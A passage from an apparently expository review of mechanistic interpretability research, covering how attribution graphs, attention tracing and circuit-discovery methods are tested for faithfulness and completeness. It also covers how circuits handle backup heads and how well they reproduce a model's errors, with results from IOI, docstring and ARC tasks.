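An attribution graph describes the corrected substitute, so its predictions need testing in the original model. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph and measured how the activations of later features changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph assigned. Features rarely had a large predicted influence but no effect, or the reverse.

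This test is easier to pass than it looks, because the researchers froze attention patterns during the ablations, which makes a direct edge almost certain to be confirmed. Only the indirect effects, in which one feature changes a second that changes a third, are a real test of the graph.

A broader check applied the same disturbance to the substitute and the model, then compared the resulting changes layer by layer. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions). But the discrepancies compounded over later layers, and the changes diverged much more in size than in direction. Larger transcoders matched the size of the changes less accurately, even though they had better completeness and replacement scores. A graph is therefore least reliable for predicting an intervention's effects many layers later, which is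 often what someone wants to know before removing an unwanted feature.

Steering experiments also suggest that the features capture only part of each mechanism. The researchers often had to set a feature to a negative multiple of its normal value to change the model's answer, because setting it to zero had too little effect.

### Why the model attends where it does

Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph shows what information an attention head moved but not why the head attended where it did. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku answers "Sally". The graph has strong edges from the first "Sally" to the answer, which show that the model copied the name but not how it found the right name to copy. The graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II had a similar gap. It traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the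 prompt but omitted the step in which the model recognized 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this gap made their graphs "essentially useless".

Four months later, the same group published a partial repair. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use the fact that a head's attention score multiplies a signal from the attending token by a signal from the attended one. If the attending token has features *u*₁ and *u*₂ and the attended one has *v*₁ and *v*₂, the score is

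(*u*₁ + *u*₂)ᵀ*W*(*v*₁ + *v*₂) = *u*₁ᵀ*Wv*₁ + *u*₁ᵀ*Wv*₂ + *u*₂ᵀ*Wv*₁ + *u*₂ᵀ*Wv*₂

where *W* is the matrix that the head uses to compare tokens. Each term measures how much one pair of features raised or lowered the attention score. In practice there are also terms for biases and for whatever the features fail to reconstruct.

In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features from what those heads could detect at "Sally", Haiku stopped copying and predicted common aunt names instead. In the multiple-choice example, the heads attended to tokens with "correct answer" features, and the researchers confirmed this by shifting those features to other options.

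The repair has drawbacks. A head divides its attention among tokens, so a full explanation also has to cover the tokens that received little or none, and researchers still have to find the important ones by hand. Kamath and colleagues also replaced the transcoder with sparse autoencoders, which break down the residual stream at every layer. This made it practical to measure each head's share of an edge, but effects through the MLP blocks are no longer linear, so an edge may be accurate only very close to the prompt studied.

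Other work studies attention directly. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, split the space in which heads compare tokens into a few interpretable parts. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. Covering 90 percent of the attribution behind an edge then took 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads, though this simpler explanation is of the retrained model rather than the original.

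### Features that stay off

A standard graph shows only active features, but an answer can also depend on a feature that has been suppressed. For example, Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and features for familiar people suppress them. To explain why the model invented a fact about someone, a researcher must know why the "can't answer" features were off, but the graph omits them. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan and a made-up "Michael Batkin". This comparison works only when the researcher already suspects what is missing.

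Suppression can matter a great deal without showing up in tests of single components. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, adapted the method to FLUX.1, an image generator with separate streams for text and image. They found a text feature that responds to "dog" and has negative edges to cat features. Reversing this feature never turned a dog into a cat in 36 attempts, and suppressing the dog features did so only once. Doing both produced a cat in 36 percent of attempts, even with weaker suppression of the dog features. (The strength of the interventions differed too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the suppressor's effect.)

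### When the errors carry the explanation

In the most worrying case for safety, Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request, written in scrambled letters, for password-stealing software. The model refused, and features related to refusal were active at the start of its reply. But almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated those features. They note that the prompt was unlike typical text, for which a transcoder works best. The average scores come from 260 short passages of ordinary text, so a good average offers little reassurance about deliberately unusual prompts.

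Better transcoders reduce the errors. *Cross-Layer TopK* divides the active features flexibly among layers and had the highest replacement and completeness scores of four designs on 100 prompts. Using neurons instead of transcoder features leaves nothing to reconstruct, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports a replacement score of 1.0 when the graph includes all MLP neurons. With only 10 to 100 active units, however, one of the two types of transcoder tested scored higher than neurons.

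*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds graphs from neurons and uses language models to label groups of them. By default, it drops every neuron that contributes less than 0.5 percent of the output score being explained, and it also freezes attention patterns. Its graphs have no error nodes, but they still leave many small contributions unexplained.

The image generator shows why the size of a pruned graph is a poor measure of how much it explains. Mazur and colleagues built graphs for 86 of its internal features and kept 80 percent of the influence within each stream. Influence was more concentrated for image-stream features, whose graphs had a median of 310 nodes, compared with 493 for text-stream features. But identified features supplied only 46 percent of the input to the image features, compared with 84 percent for the text features. Error nodes supplied another 30 percent of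 the input to the image features and 3.5 percent to the text features. The 80 percent threshold does not count influence from error nodes, so the image graphs could be smaller and still leave more unexplained.

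## Circuit completeness: backups, redundancy and removal tests

A circuit can reproduce a behavior almost perfectly without being the only part of the network that can produce it. A faithfulness test can't reveal a second mechanism outside the circuit, because it ablates everything outside the circuit. Researchers therefore also run the reverse experiment, ablating the circuit and leaving everything else in place. The result matters to anyone who hopes to disable a harmful behavior by removing its circuit.

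### Two tests of completeness

A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the behavior, including backups. To test this, Wang and colleagues remove the same parts from the circuit and from the model and check that the two still behave alike. If *F* is the average logit difference, *M* the full model, *C* the circuit and *K* any subset of the circuit, the incompleteness score is

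|*F*(*C* ∖ *K*) − *F*(*M* ∖ *K*)|

where *C* ∖ *K* is the circuit without *K* and *M* ∖ *K* is the model without *K*. A complete circuit has a low score for every possible *K*.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use a simpler test. They ablate the whole circuit at once and score what is left on the same scale as faithfulness:

completeness = (model without the circuit − fully ablated model) / (full model − fully ablated model)

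The ideal score is 0. If the full model has a logit difference of 2, the fully ablated model has −2, and the model without the circuit has −1.6, the score is 0.4 / 4 = 0.1. Removing the circuit therefore destroys 90 percent of the behavior, and this percentage is the circuit's necessity.

Wang and colleagues' test includes both simpler tests as special cases. When *K* is empty, it compares the circuit with the model, which is the faithfulness test, as Niels and Iván point out in a critique on the forum LessWrong. When *K* is the whole circuit, it compares the fully ablated model with the model without the circuit, as Marks and colleagues do. Some omissions can be detected only with subsets between these two extremes. Suppose a behavior needs component A together with either B or a backup, B′. The circuit of A and B works alone, and removing it destroys the behavior because nothing can replace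 A. It therefore gets a perfect score on both simpler tests even though it omits B′. Removing only B reveals the omission, because the circuit fails while the model can still produce the behavior using B′.

The full test is impractical, since even a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. Most researchers use the simple test instead, and some small circuits do well on it. In a 70-million-parameter model, Marks and colleagues eliminated subject-verb agreement by ablating only a few features from their circuits, while getting the same effect with neurons meant ablating hundreds. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found circuits of about 200 neurons that were nearly perfect on both this test and faithfulness. Gao and colleagues report that mean ablation leads to much more complete circuits than activation patching, perhaps because patching from a similar prompt leaves in place whatever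 the two prompts share.

### Why additive completeness is not enough

Arora and colleagues also use "completeness" for additive completeness, the property that attribution scores add up to the output. This property can hold exactly even when the attribution misses a backup.

Removing a unit that has all of the attribution can leave the output unchanged. For example, a network could have an input *x*, a primary unit *p* = *x*, a backup unit *q* = ReLU(*x* − 2*p*), and the output *p* + *q*. As *x* rises from 0 to 1, *p* rises to 1 while *q* stays at zero. The path that goes only through *p* contributes 1 and the paths through *q* contribute nothing, so the contributions add up exactly to the output of 1. If we set *p* to zero while keeping *x* at 1, *q* becomes ReLU(1) = 1 and the output is still 1.

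The graph completeness score of an attribution graph doesn't help either, since calculating it involves no ablation.

### OR, AND and additive gates

Wang and colleagues motivate their test with a model that has two identical routes to the right answer, either of which is enough. One route alone is a faithful circuit, and it is minimal because breaking any link in it stops the circuit from producing the answer. A search that favors small circuits will therefore keep one route and discard the other. If we then remove the kept route from both the circuit and the model, the circuit is empty, but the model still gives the right answer by the other route.

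This arrangement is an OR gate. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, distinguish it from two other ways in which a component can depend on its inputs:

| Gate | When the component has its effect | Result of removing one input | Method that finds all the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Only if every input is present | Effect almost disappears | Noising |
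| OR | If at least one input is present | Almost no change | Denoising |
| Additive | More strongly with each input present | Partial loss | Either |

Most search methods use noising, which corrupts parts of a clean run, so they tend to miss backups. EAP, which scores every edge separately, misses the inputs to OR gates entirely.

Neither a faithfulness test nor a removal test can show on its own that a circuit contains the whole mechanism. A faithful circuit needs every input of an AND gate but only one input of an OR gate. A circuit that passes the removal test needs every input of an OR gate but only one input of an AND gate, because removing that one is enough to disable the gate.

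Chen and colleagues therefore search by both noising and denoising. They label edges found only by noising as AND, only by denoising as OR, and by both as additive. They checked the labels in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same component. For AND gates, removing one edge did about as much damage as removing two. For OR gates, removing one did little, and for additive gates, removing two did much more than removing one. On IOI, the inputs to an OR gate almost always came from heads with the same role, as expected of backups, while AND gates combined heads with different roles.

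Circuits from the two-way search were about as faithful as circuits of the same size from noising alone, and removing them did more damage. The two-way search was also more repeatable. With Edge Pruning and 1,000 edges on IOI, circuits from different random seeds differed by about 90 more edges on average with noising alone than with the two-way search. A noising search has to choose arbitrarily among redundant inputs, which may help explain why circuits for the same task often share so few edges.

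The labels are approximate. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, many additive edges will look like AND edges. The scheme also has no label for a component that responds to either of two inputs but not to both together.

### Backup heads in the IOI circuit

GPT-2 small has something close to an OR gate in its IOI circuit. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads took over the copying. This is called self-repair, or the Hydra effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that it may come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and so favors models that can work without them.

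They labeled the eight heads with the most direct influence after the ablation as backup name movers. Only four of these closely resemble the name movers. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both, and the remaining two mainly copy the subject, which is the wrong answer.

Judged by faithfulness alone, a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backups or the negative name movers, was better than the 26-head circuit. Its logit difference was within about 0.1 of the model's 3.56, whereas the 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46. But when Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole groups of heads from both the simpler circuit and the model, the model kept much more of its logit difference than the circuit did. The 26-head circuit passed these tests.

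The circuit failed a harder test, in which Wang and colleagues built *K* one head at a time, choosing heads to maximize the incompleteness score. Scores reached 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's original logit difference, and were similarly high for the simpler circuit. The sets that produced these scores usually mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret them. Even after a deliberate search for backups, the circuit did not account for how the model behaves when parts of it are missing.

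Whether a circuit should include backups is debatable, as Niels and Iván acknowledge. A circuit can reasonably leave out a component that does almost nothing on ordinary prompts if the aim is to describe how the intact model answers those prompts, but not if the aim is to predict what happens after an intervention.

Niels and Iván also object that the test removes parts of the circuit but never adds any. Suppose component A performs a task alone, while two other components cancel because one always outputs +1 and the other always outputs −1. A circuit of A and the +1 component gives wrong answers and counts as incomplete. Removing the +1 component makes the circuit complete, even though "incomplete" ordinarily means that something is missing.

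### Pinning the backups

Self-repair also distorts rankings of individual components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain the problem with a standard example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown, so a simple removal test implies that her throw made no difference. The usual solution is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, in which case the bottle survives unless Suzy throws.

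The equivalent in a network is to pin downstream components at the values they had on the original prompt, so that they cannot compensate for an ablation. Since researchers rarely know in advance which components are backups, Vaidyanathan and colleagues average over many random choices of what to pin. On IOI, this reversed the ranking of the two groups:

| Group | Effect of ablation | Effect with downstream components pinned |
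|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backup name movers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The pinned-effect column measures which heads produced the behavior on the original prompt. The ordinary-effect column measures what would happen if someone removed those heads, so it is the relevant one for disabling the behavior.

Pinning also doesn't always improve a search for circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues built a search method that learns which sets of heads have the largest effect when ablated together. Pinning all eligible heads during the search produced circuits that were worse on every measure in GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3 1.7B, it made circuits more specific to their task, but less faithful and less necessary.

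Testing heads in sets helped more reliably, because ablating a head together with its backup reveals an effect that ablating either one alone does not. Starting with large sets and gradually shrinking them gave better circuits in all three models than testing single heads throughout.

The best circuit for removing a behavior was often not the best one for reproducing it. In 12 of 15 combinations of model and task, the standard version of this method did better on necessity than *Matryoshka attribution*, which is trained for faithfulness. *Matryoshka attribution* did better on faithfulness in eight of the 15.

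### Circuits that are necessary for everything

Ablating a circuit can destroy a behavior simply because the circuit contains components that the model needs for many tasks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore subtract the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the target task. On four of five tasks in Qwen3, removing the heads that one version of EAP-IG ranked highest damaged the target task about as much as removing the heads picked by the strongest methods. On three of the five, however, it damaged the other tasks more on average than the target.

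Li and Subramani examined this problem across five models and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colors, and two sets of science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the 10 percent of nodes with the highest attribution. They defined the task's circuit as the nodes that made this cut on at least half of the prompts, and then measured two properties:

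- Consistency is the share of a single prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit, which they call reuse.
- Specificity is the accuracy lost on a task when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average loss on that task when the other tasks' circuits are ablated.

Using EAP-IG, they found that the results depended heavily on the size of the nodes:

| Nodes | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
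|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are nearly the same from prompt to prompt, but removing a task's circuit hurts performance on that task barely more than removing another task's circuit. Neuron circuits are much more specific to their tasks, but on a typical prompt, they omit about 96 percent of the neurons that the attribution method scores highest. In a 2-billion-parameter model, circuits of sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent across prompts.

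To measure necessity, Li and Subramani compared each circuit with a control set of random nodes from the remainder, matched in number and type:

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / original accuracy

This guards against counting damage that any removal of that size would cause. Most circuits passed, including neuron circuits with very low reuse. Boolean logic circuits had low necessity at both levels, despite high reuse among heads and MLP blocks. Ablating the neuron circuit for IOI did not change IOI accuracy, perhaps because IOI relies mainly on attention heads, which neuron circuits do not contain.

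The lack of specificity comes largely from MLP blocks. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, they make up about 4 percent of the nodes but up to 41 percent of a circuit. Seventeen components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. One of the other three was an attention head that directed most of its attention to the marker at the beginning of the text.

For most tasks, ablating the components of the task's circuit that were outside the shared core hurt other tasks at least as much as the task itself. Addition was an exception. Ablating the components in its circuit but not in another task's removed 95 percent of the accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks.

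Li and Subramani note that sharing may be a real feature of how models work. A model could well use the same machinery to look up information in many tasks. But a circuit made of shared machinery does not explain what is distinctive about one behavior, and nobody could use it to remove only that behavior.

The choice of attribution method affected circuits more than the choice of task did. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of nodes in both divided by the number in either. For heads and MLP blocks, the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP (the single-pass method that Arora and colleagues used for neurons) found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks. The specificity gap was also larger under RelP, at 5.4 points, so some of the apparent sharing may come from EAP-IG rather than from the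 models.

### Testing what remains

A removal test based on an average score can miss information that survives in the rest of the model. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) apply a stricter criterion they call independence. After they ablate the circuit, the remainder's scores on individual prompts should be statistically unrelated to the full model's. If the remainder still tends to score higher on the prompts where the full model does, it retains some of the relevant information, whatever its average score.

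They also test minimality, the requirement that a circuit contain no unnecessary edges. They add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the path's edges, and record how much the score changes. They repeat this a thousand times or more to learn how much removing an irrelevant edge typically changes the score. An edge in the original circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it changes the score by no more than that.

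| Circuit | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|
| Two known programs built into small transformers | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing repeated text (induction) | Pass | Pass |
| Naming the next variable in Python documentation | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a year later than a given one | Fail | Fail |

The two discovered circuits that passed at least one test are small and come from toy models. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 percent of the edges in the IOI circuit, and about half of the edges in the circuit for years, with little effect on faithfulness. A pass on independence is weaker evidence than a failure, because it means only that the test detected no relationship, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the test would miss one.

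Wang and colleagues had found that every head in the IOI circuit mattered, but their minimality test was more lenient. They tested whole heads instead of edges, and before testing each head they could remove other heads chosen to make its effect visible. For example, a backup head easily passes the test once the name mover heads have been removed.

Shi and colleagues also found that ablating any of the four published circuits did more damage than ablating a random circuit of the same size drawn from the rest of the model. But on IOI and the task about years, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating the circuit alone when the replacement signals came from another prompt, though not when they were zeros. One possible reason is that a partly ablated model mixes signals from two prompts, which can push its output further from the original than replacing everything would. Shi and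 colleagues conclude that the effect of removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

*Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) looks for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single prompt. It scores them from 0 to 1 by how closely they match the model, penalizing undershooting and overshooting equally. On multiple-choice exam questions, Wu and Barez searched with several paraphrases of each question and kept the most faithful circuit. Circuits with 5,000 edges, or 1.3 percent of those in a one-billion-parameter model, scored about 0.6 on average. Plain EAP-IG needed about 200,000 edges to do as well.

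When Wu and Barez ablated the circuits, the remainders scored only about 0.1 to 0.2, whichever method had found the circuit. They take this as support for the circuits' necessity, but the remainders scored just as low when the circuits themselves were unfaithful, so the removal test could not separate good circuits from bad ones. Wu and Barez explain that if a circuit and its remainder both fail, neither contains a set of edges that can produce the behavior alone. An AND gate with one input in each would have this effect, because ablating either side disables the gate.

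## Errors and rare inputs that average scores conceal

GPT-2 small gets fewer than 1% of IOI prompts wrong, so a circuit can miss nearly all of the model's mistakes and still have a high average score. Zhang and colleagues therefore score circuits separately on the prompts the model gets right and the prompts it gets wrong. Correct agreement is the share of the model's right answers that the circuit also gives. Error agreement is the share of the model's wrong answers that the circuit reproduces exactly, so a circuit gets no credit for answering correctly where the model was wrong or for making a different mistake.

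### Good on successes, poor on errors

Zhang and colleagues tested IOI in GPT-2 small and a docstring task, in which a four-layer model has to name the next argument in a Python function's documentation. From the MIB benchmark they took subtraction and two sets of multiple-choice science questions, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, for models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. A model's answer is the candidate with the highest logit. IOI has two candidates, the docstring task 14 and subtraction 100. The researchers left out the task about years because GPT-2 small makes no errors on it.

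For IOI and the docstring task, they used mean ablation, resample ablation and optimal ablation. Optimal ablation replaces each omitted component's signal with a constant, trained to bring the circuit's output as close as possible to the model's. On IOI, mean ablation gave these results:

| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published circuit | 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
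| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | About 264 edges | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

In a sample of 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small was right 99,116 times and wrong 884 times. The published circuit matches 99.5 percent of the right answers, or about 98,620, and 15.2 percent of the wrong ones, or about 134. It therefore agrees with the model on 98.8 percent of all prompts. Matching the other 750 errors would raise that figure by only 0.75 percentage points. A rule that always picked the indirect object, which is the right answer, would match none of the errors but would still agree with the model on 99.1 percent of prompts, more often than the circuit does.

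There are only two candidate names, so when the circuit doesn't reproduce one of the model's errors, it must have picked the right name. The published circuit is therefore right on 85 percent of the prompts where GPT-2 small is wrong. Overall, the circuit is slightly more accurate than the model, with 99.4 percent of prompts correct compared to 99.1 percent.

Resample ablation raises the published circuit's error agreement to 40.6 percent but lowers its correct agreement to 91.2 percent. Per 100,000 prompts, the circuit reproduces about 225 more of the model's errors and loses about 8,200 more of its right answers. A circuit that makes many more mistakes will match some of the model's mistakes by chance, so the higher error agreement is weak evidence of a better explanation. Under optimal ablation, the same circuit matches nearly all of the model's right answers and 10 percent of its errors.

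### Possible explanations for the gap

Circuits may match a model's wrong answers less often than its right ones partly because search methods have few errors to learn from on IOI, but the gap also appears where errors are common. Gemma-2 2B wrongly answered 38 percent of the questions used to find its ARC-Challenge circuits. Its circuit with 1 percent of the edges matched 80.3 percent of its right answers but only 54.4 percent of its wrong ones. MIB's summary scores for this model and task, a CPR of 1.00 and a CMD of 0.05, don't show this difference.

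Giving a model's errors more weight in the search produces a circuit that reproduces more of those errors but fewer of the model's correct answers. In an ACDC search on IOI, giving errors half of the total weight raised the circuit's agreement with GPT-2 small from 9.3 to 37.0 percent on prompts the model got wrong, and lowered it from 98.7 to 91.0 percent on prompts the model got right. At GPT-2 small's error rate, the new circuit would reproduce about 245 more errors per 100,000 prompts and about 7,600 fewer correct answers. Searching on 500 prompts the model got right and 500 it got wrong had a similar effect.

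The search objective may also cause circuits to miss the model's errors. A search that rewards right answers can drop the components that cause wrong ones. The ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning searches instead minimized KL divergence from the full model's output, which doesn't depend on which answer is right. This objective penalizes missed errors, but sometimes only slightly. If the model gives the wrong name a probability of 51 percent and the circuit gives it 49 percent, their answers differ but the divergence is just 0.0008.

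If most errors are near-ties like this one, small inaccuracies in the circuit will flip them more often than they flip confident right answers. Zhang and colleagues tested this by pairing errors with right answers that had almost the same margin between the model's two highest candidate logits. On IOI, 805 of the 884 errors had a match. The published circuit still reproduced 94.9 percent of the paired right answers and only 14.8 percent of the errors, and a gap remained for every circuit and ablation.

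On ARC, near-ties explain much more of the gap between agreement on right answers and agreement on errors. A circuit with 2 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's edges matched 80.0 percent of all right answers on ARC-Challenge, but only 46.7 percent of the right answers paired with errors. It matched 54.9 percent of the paired errors, so the gap reversed. On ARC-Easy, however, Gemma's circuits kept a gap of 15 to 21 points at sizes from 5 to 20 percent of the graph.

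A model's weak preferences may be harder for any small circuit to capture. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that when a model's preference changes little between the clean and corrupted versions of a prompt, attribution is spread over more edges, so a circuit of fixed size contains a smaller share of it. They also argue that extreme faithfulness scores on single prompts, like those Miller and colleagues found, mostly come from dividing by a number close to zero. They point out that the absolute difference between circuit and model tends to be smaller on those prompts. This explanation doesn't apply to error agreement, which involves no such division for each prompt.

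The circuit might also be missing only a constant bias toward certain answers. For Qwen-2.5 0.5B on ARC-Challenge, adding a fixed correction for each answer option raised error agreement from 38.5 to 62.8 percent and correct agreement from 59.3 to 70.3 percent. The corrupted prompts in this test replace the answer letters with numbers, so the ablation itself may have distorted the preference among letters. On IOI, Zhang and colleagues improved error agreement by drawing the replacement signals from prompts that the model gets wrong, but shifting the logits toward the subject's name recovered at least as many errors. A repair has to recover more errors than this shift does before it counts as a better explanation of the computation.

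The docstring task shows why a circuit's agreement with the model on right answers and its agreement on errors matter more than the gap between them. The model gets 35 percent of these prompts wrong. Under mean ablation, a 500-edge EAP-IG circuit matched 69.4 percent of the model's errors and 65.6 percent of its right answers. The usual gap was gone, but the circuit missed about a third of each. Under optimal ablation, it matched 89.9 percent of right answers and 60.0 percent of errors, so the gap returned. For the published docstring circuit, switching from mean to resample ablation shrank the gap from 41 to 8 points, mainly because agreement on right answers fell from 77 to 47 percent.

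### Restoring the missing errors

The published IOI circuit helped predict one kind of error. It implies that the model finds the answer by detecting which name repeats, so repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" into the prompt. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent when the inserted sentence mentioned John instead. They acknowledge that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit, and that they don't understand what determines where the S-inhibition heads attend.

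Many of the model's ordinary errors also involve the S-inhibition heads. The published circuit keeps each head at only one token position, such as the end of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues searched 3,574 omitted combinations of a head and a position for parts to add to the circuit. They used gradients to pick promising candidates, tested them singly and in groups, and kept additions that reproduced more errors. They penalized larger circuits and any loss of more than half a point in correct agreement.

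The final circuit had 63 additions. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 14.2 to 75.1 percent on the prompts the model got wrong, and fell from 99.34 to 98.93 percent on those it got right. This means the larger circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors and 106 fewer of its correct answers. Overall agreement rose by only about a tenth of a percentage point, so an average score would barely show the improvement on errors.

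In one control, shifting the original circuit's logits toward the subject, with the same loss of right answers, raised error agreement to only 20.4 percent. In another, random additions with the same structure gave between 17.3 and 41.3 percent, with a median of 29.3. About a quarter of the improvement might therefore come from leaving more of the model intact, regardless of which parts, and the rest from the search's choice of parts.

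The additions also worked under resample ablation, which the search had not used. Error agreement rose from 40.9 to 60.9 percent and correct agreement from 91.4 to 97.7 percent. It is less certain how much the additions reduce correct agreement under mean ablation. In a further check on 5,200 prompts, it fell by 0.85 points. At that rate, the circuit would have lost agreement on about 220 correct answers in the larger test, more than the 137 errors on which it gained agreement.

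### How the object changes the name

In the published explanation, the object being given does not affect the choice of name. The added heads bring in information about that object, which changes what the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers. The name movers then attend more to the subject and copy the wrong name. For example, on a prompt where the right answer is "Sara", the added signals make the circuit answer "Courtney".

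Zhang and colleagues tested this route by patching the altered S-inhibition signal from the larger circuit into the original one, only at the queries of the three groups of name movers. The original circuit then made the same mistake as the model on 120 of the 137 recovered prompts, so its existing heads could produce most of these errors once they received the altered signal.

To check the object's role, they replaced the information that the added heads read from it with information from the word "snack", leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. This restored the right answer on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated the swap but held the S-inhibition outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object therefore acts largely through the S-inhibition heads, but the other 39 corrections must have come through other routes. The experiment doesn't identify which properties of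 an object such as "bone" matter.

A separate route starts in the first layer, where five heads change the representation of the correct name. Later, the name movers retrieve that name less and the negative name movers retrieve it more, both of which favor the subject. Patching only the name movers' keys at the correct name reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. Since 120 and 35 add up to 155, at least 18 of the errors can be caused by either change alone.

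### Whether the missing computation is diffuse

Most of the computation missing from this circuit was concentrated in the 63 additions, which are 1.8 percent of the candidates, rather than spread thinly across the network. Most of the recovered errors can arise through one connection between heads that were already in the circuit, though the inputs to that connection are spread more widely. The repair needed more than twice as many additions as the original circuit had nodes, and it left 56 of the 225 errors unexplained. Those errors may depend on many small contributions or on a few that the search overlooked. The search also relied on 463 known errors, which a researcher looking for an unknown failure would not have.

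Researchers have also corrected many errors in larger models with small interventions. In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied five recurring kinds of mistake on school math problems in each of two eight-billion-parameter models. They looked for rows in the MLP weight matrices that they could switch off to correct these mistakes. Switching off less than 1 percent of the rows raised accuracy on these problems from 0–36 percent to 76–95 percent. Control circuits that started from random rows averaged no more than 13.5 percent.

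These accuracies include the problems used to find the rows. On rephrased versions of those problems, switching off the same rows raised accuracy by an average of 46 points in Llama 3.1 8B but only 15 in Qwen3 8B. Mixed collections of errors were also harder to correct. Switching off about 1.5 percent of the rows brought accuracy on such a collection to 50.5 percent in Qwen.

An error that a small change can fix may still involve many parts of the model. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) examines why models close a nested expression with the wrong number of parentheses. Many heads and neurons contribute to the answer, but most are reliable only for certain numbers of parentheses, and errors occur when the unreliable ones outweigh the reliable ones. In CodeLlama-7B, one attention head was right almost 100 percent of the time, while the full model averaged 96 percent.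 A circuit built around that head would perform the task very well without explaining any of the model's mistakes.

Rai and colleagues corrected the errors by strengthening reliable heads and leaving the unreliable components in place. In GPT-2 XL, amplifying ten heads raised accuracy on three and four closing parentheses from 0 to about 100 percent. In Pythia-6.9B, amplifying either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads had the same effect. Neither set can be the only source of the error, so correcting it with a few heads doesn't show that only a few components cause it.

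### The worst of a million pairs

Error agreement can be measured only when the model makes mistakes, but a circuit can also fail on prompts that the model gets right. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for such failures in the published circuits for IOI, the docstring task and the task about years. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted prompts and measured the KL divergence between model and circuit on all million pairs. They repeated the test with a million pairs matched as in the original datasets, where the corrupted IOI prompt keeps the clean prompt's place and object.

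| KL divergence | IOI | Docstring | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any pairing: mean | 5.15 | 3.91 | 2.09 |
| Any pairing: 99th percentile | 9.25 | 8.03 | 4.23 |
| Any pairing: 99.9th percentile | 10.81 | 9.46 | 4.63 |
| Any pairing: maximum | 14.64 | 12.07 | 5.31 |
| Original pairing: mean | 0.59 | 1.38 | 0.08 |
| Original pairing: 99th percentile | 2.49 | 4.57 | 0.33 |
| Original pairing: 99.9th percentile | 3.85 | 6.06 | 0.46 |
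| Original pairing: maximum | 8.83 | 9.97 | 0.60 |

The worst IOI pair has an ordinary prompt, in which Sean gives a basketball to Tiffany. The model assigns "Tiffany" a probability close to 1, but the circuit assigns it less than one in a million and ranks "them" first.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst IOI prompts involve romantic objects, and they suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in such contexts. Six of the ten worst pairs mention a kiss or a necklace. But four of those six use the same prompt about Erica and Justin, so they represent only three different prompts, and the other four pairs represent three prompts about a basketball. Better evidence comes from grouping all million pairs by object, which shows especially high extremes for "kiss" and "necklace", though some other objects do badly too. The dataset has only eight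 objects, so it can't establish that romance is what matters.

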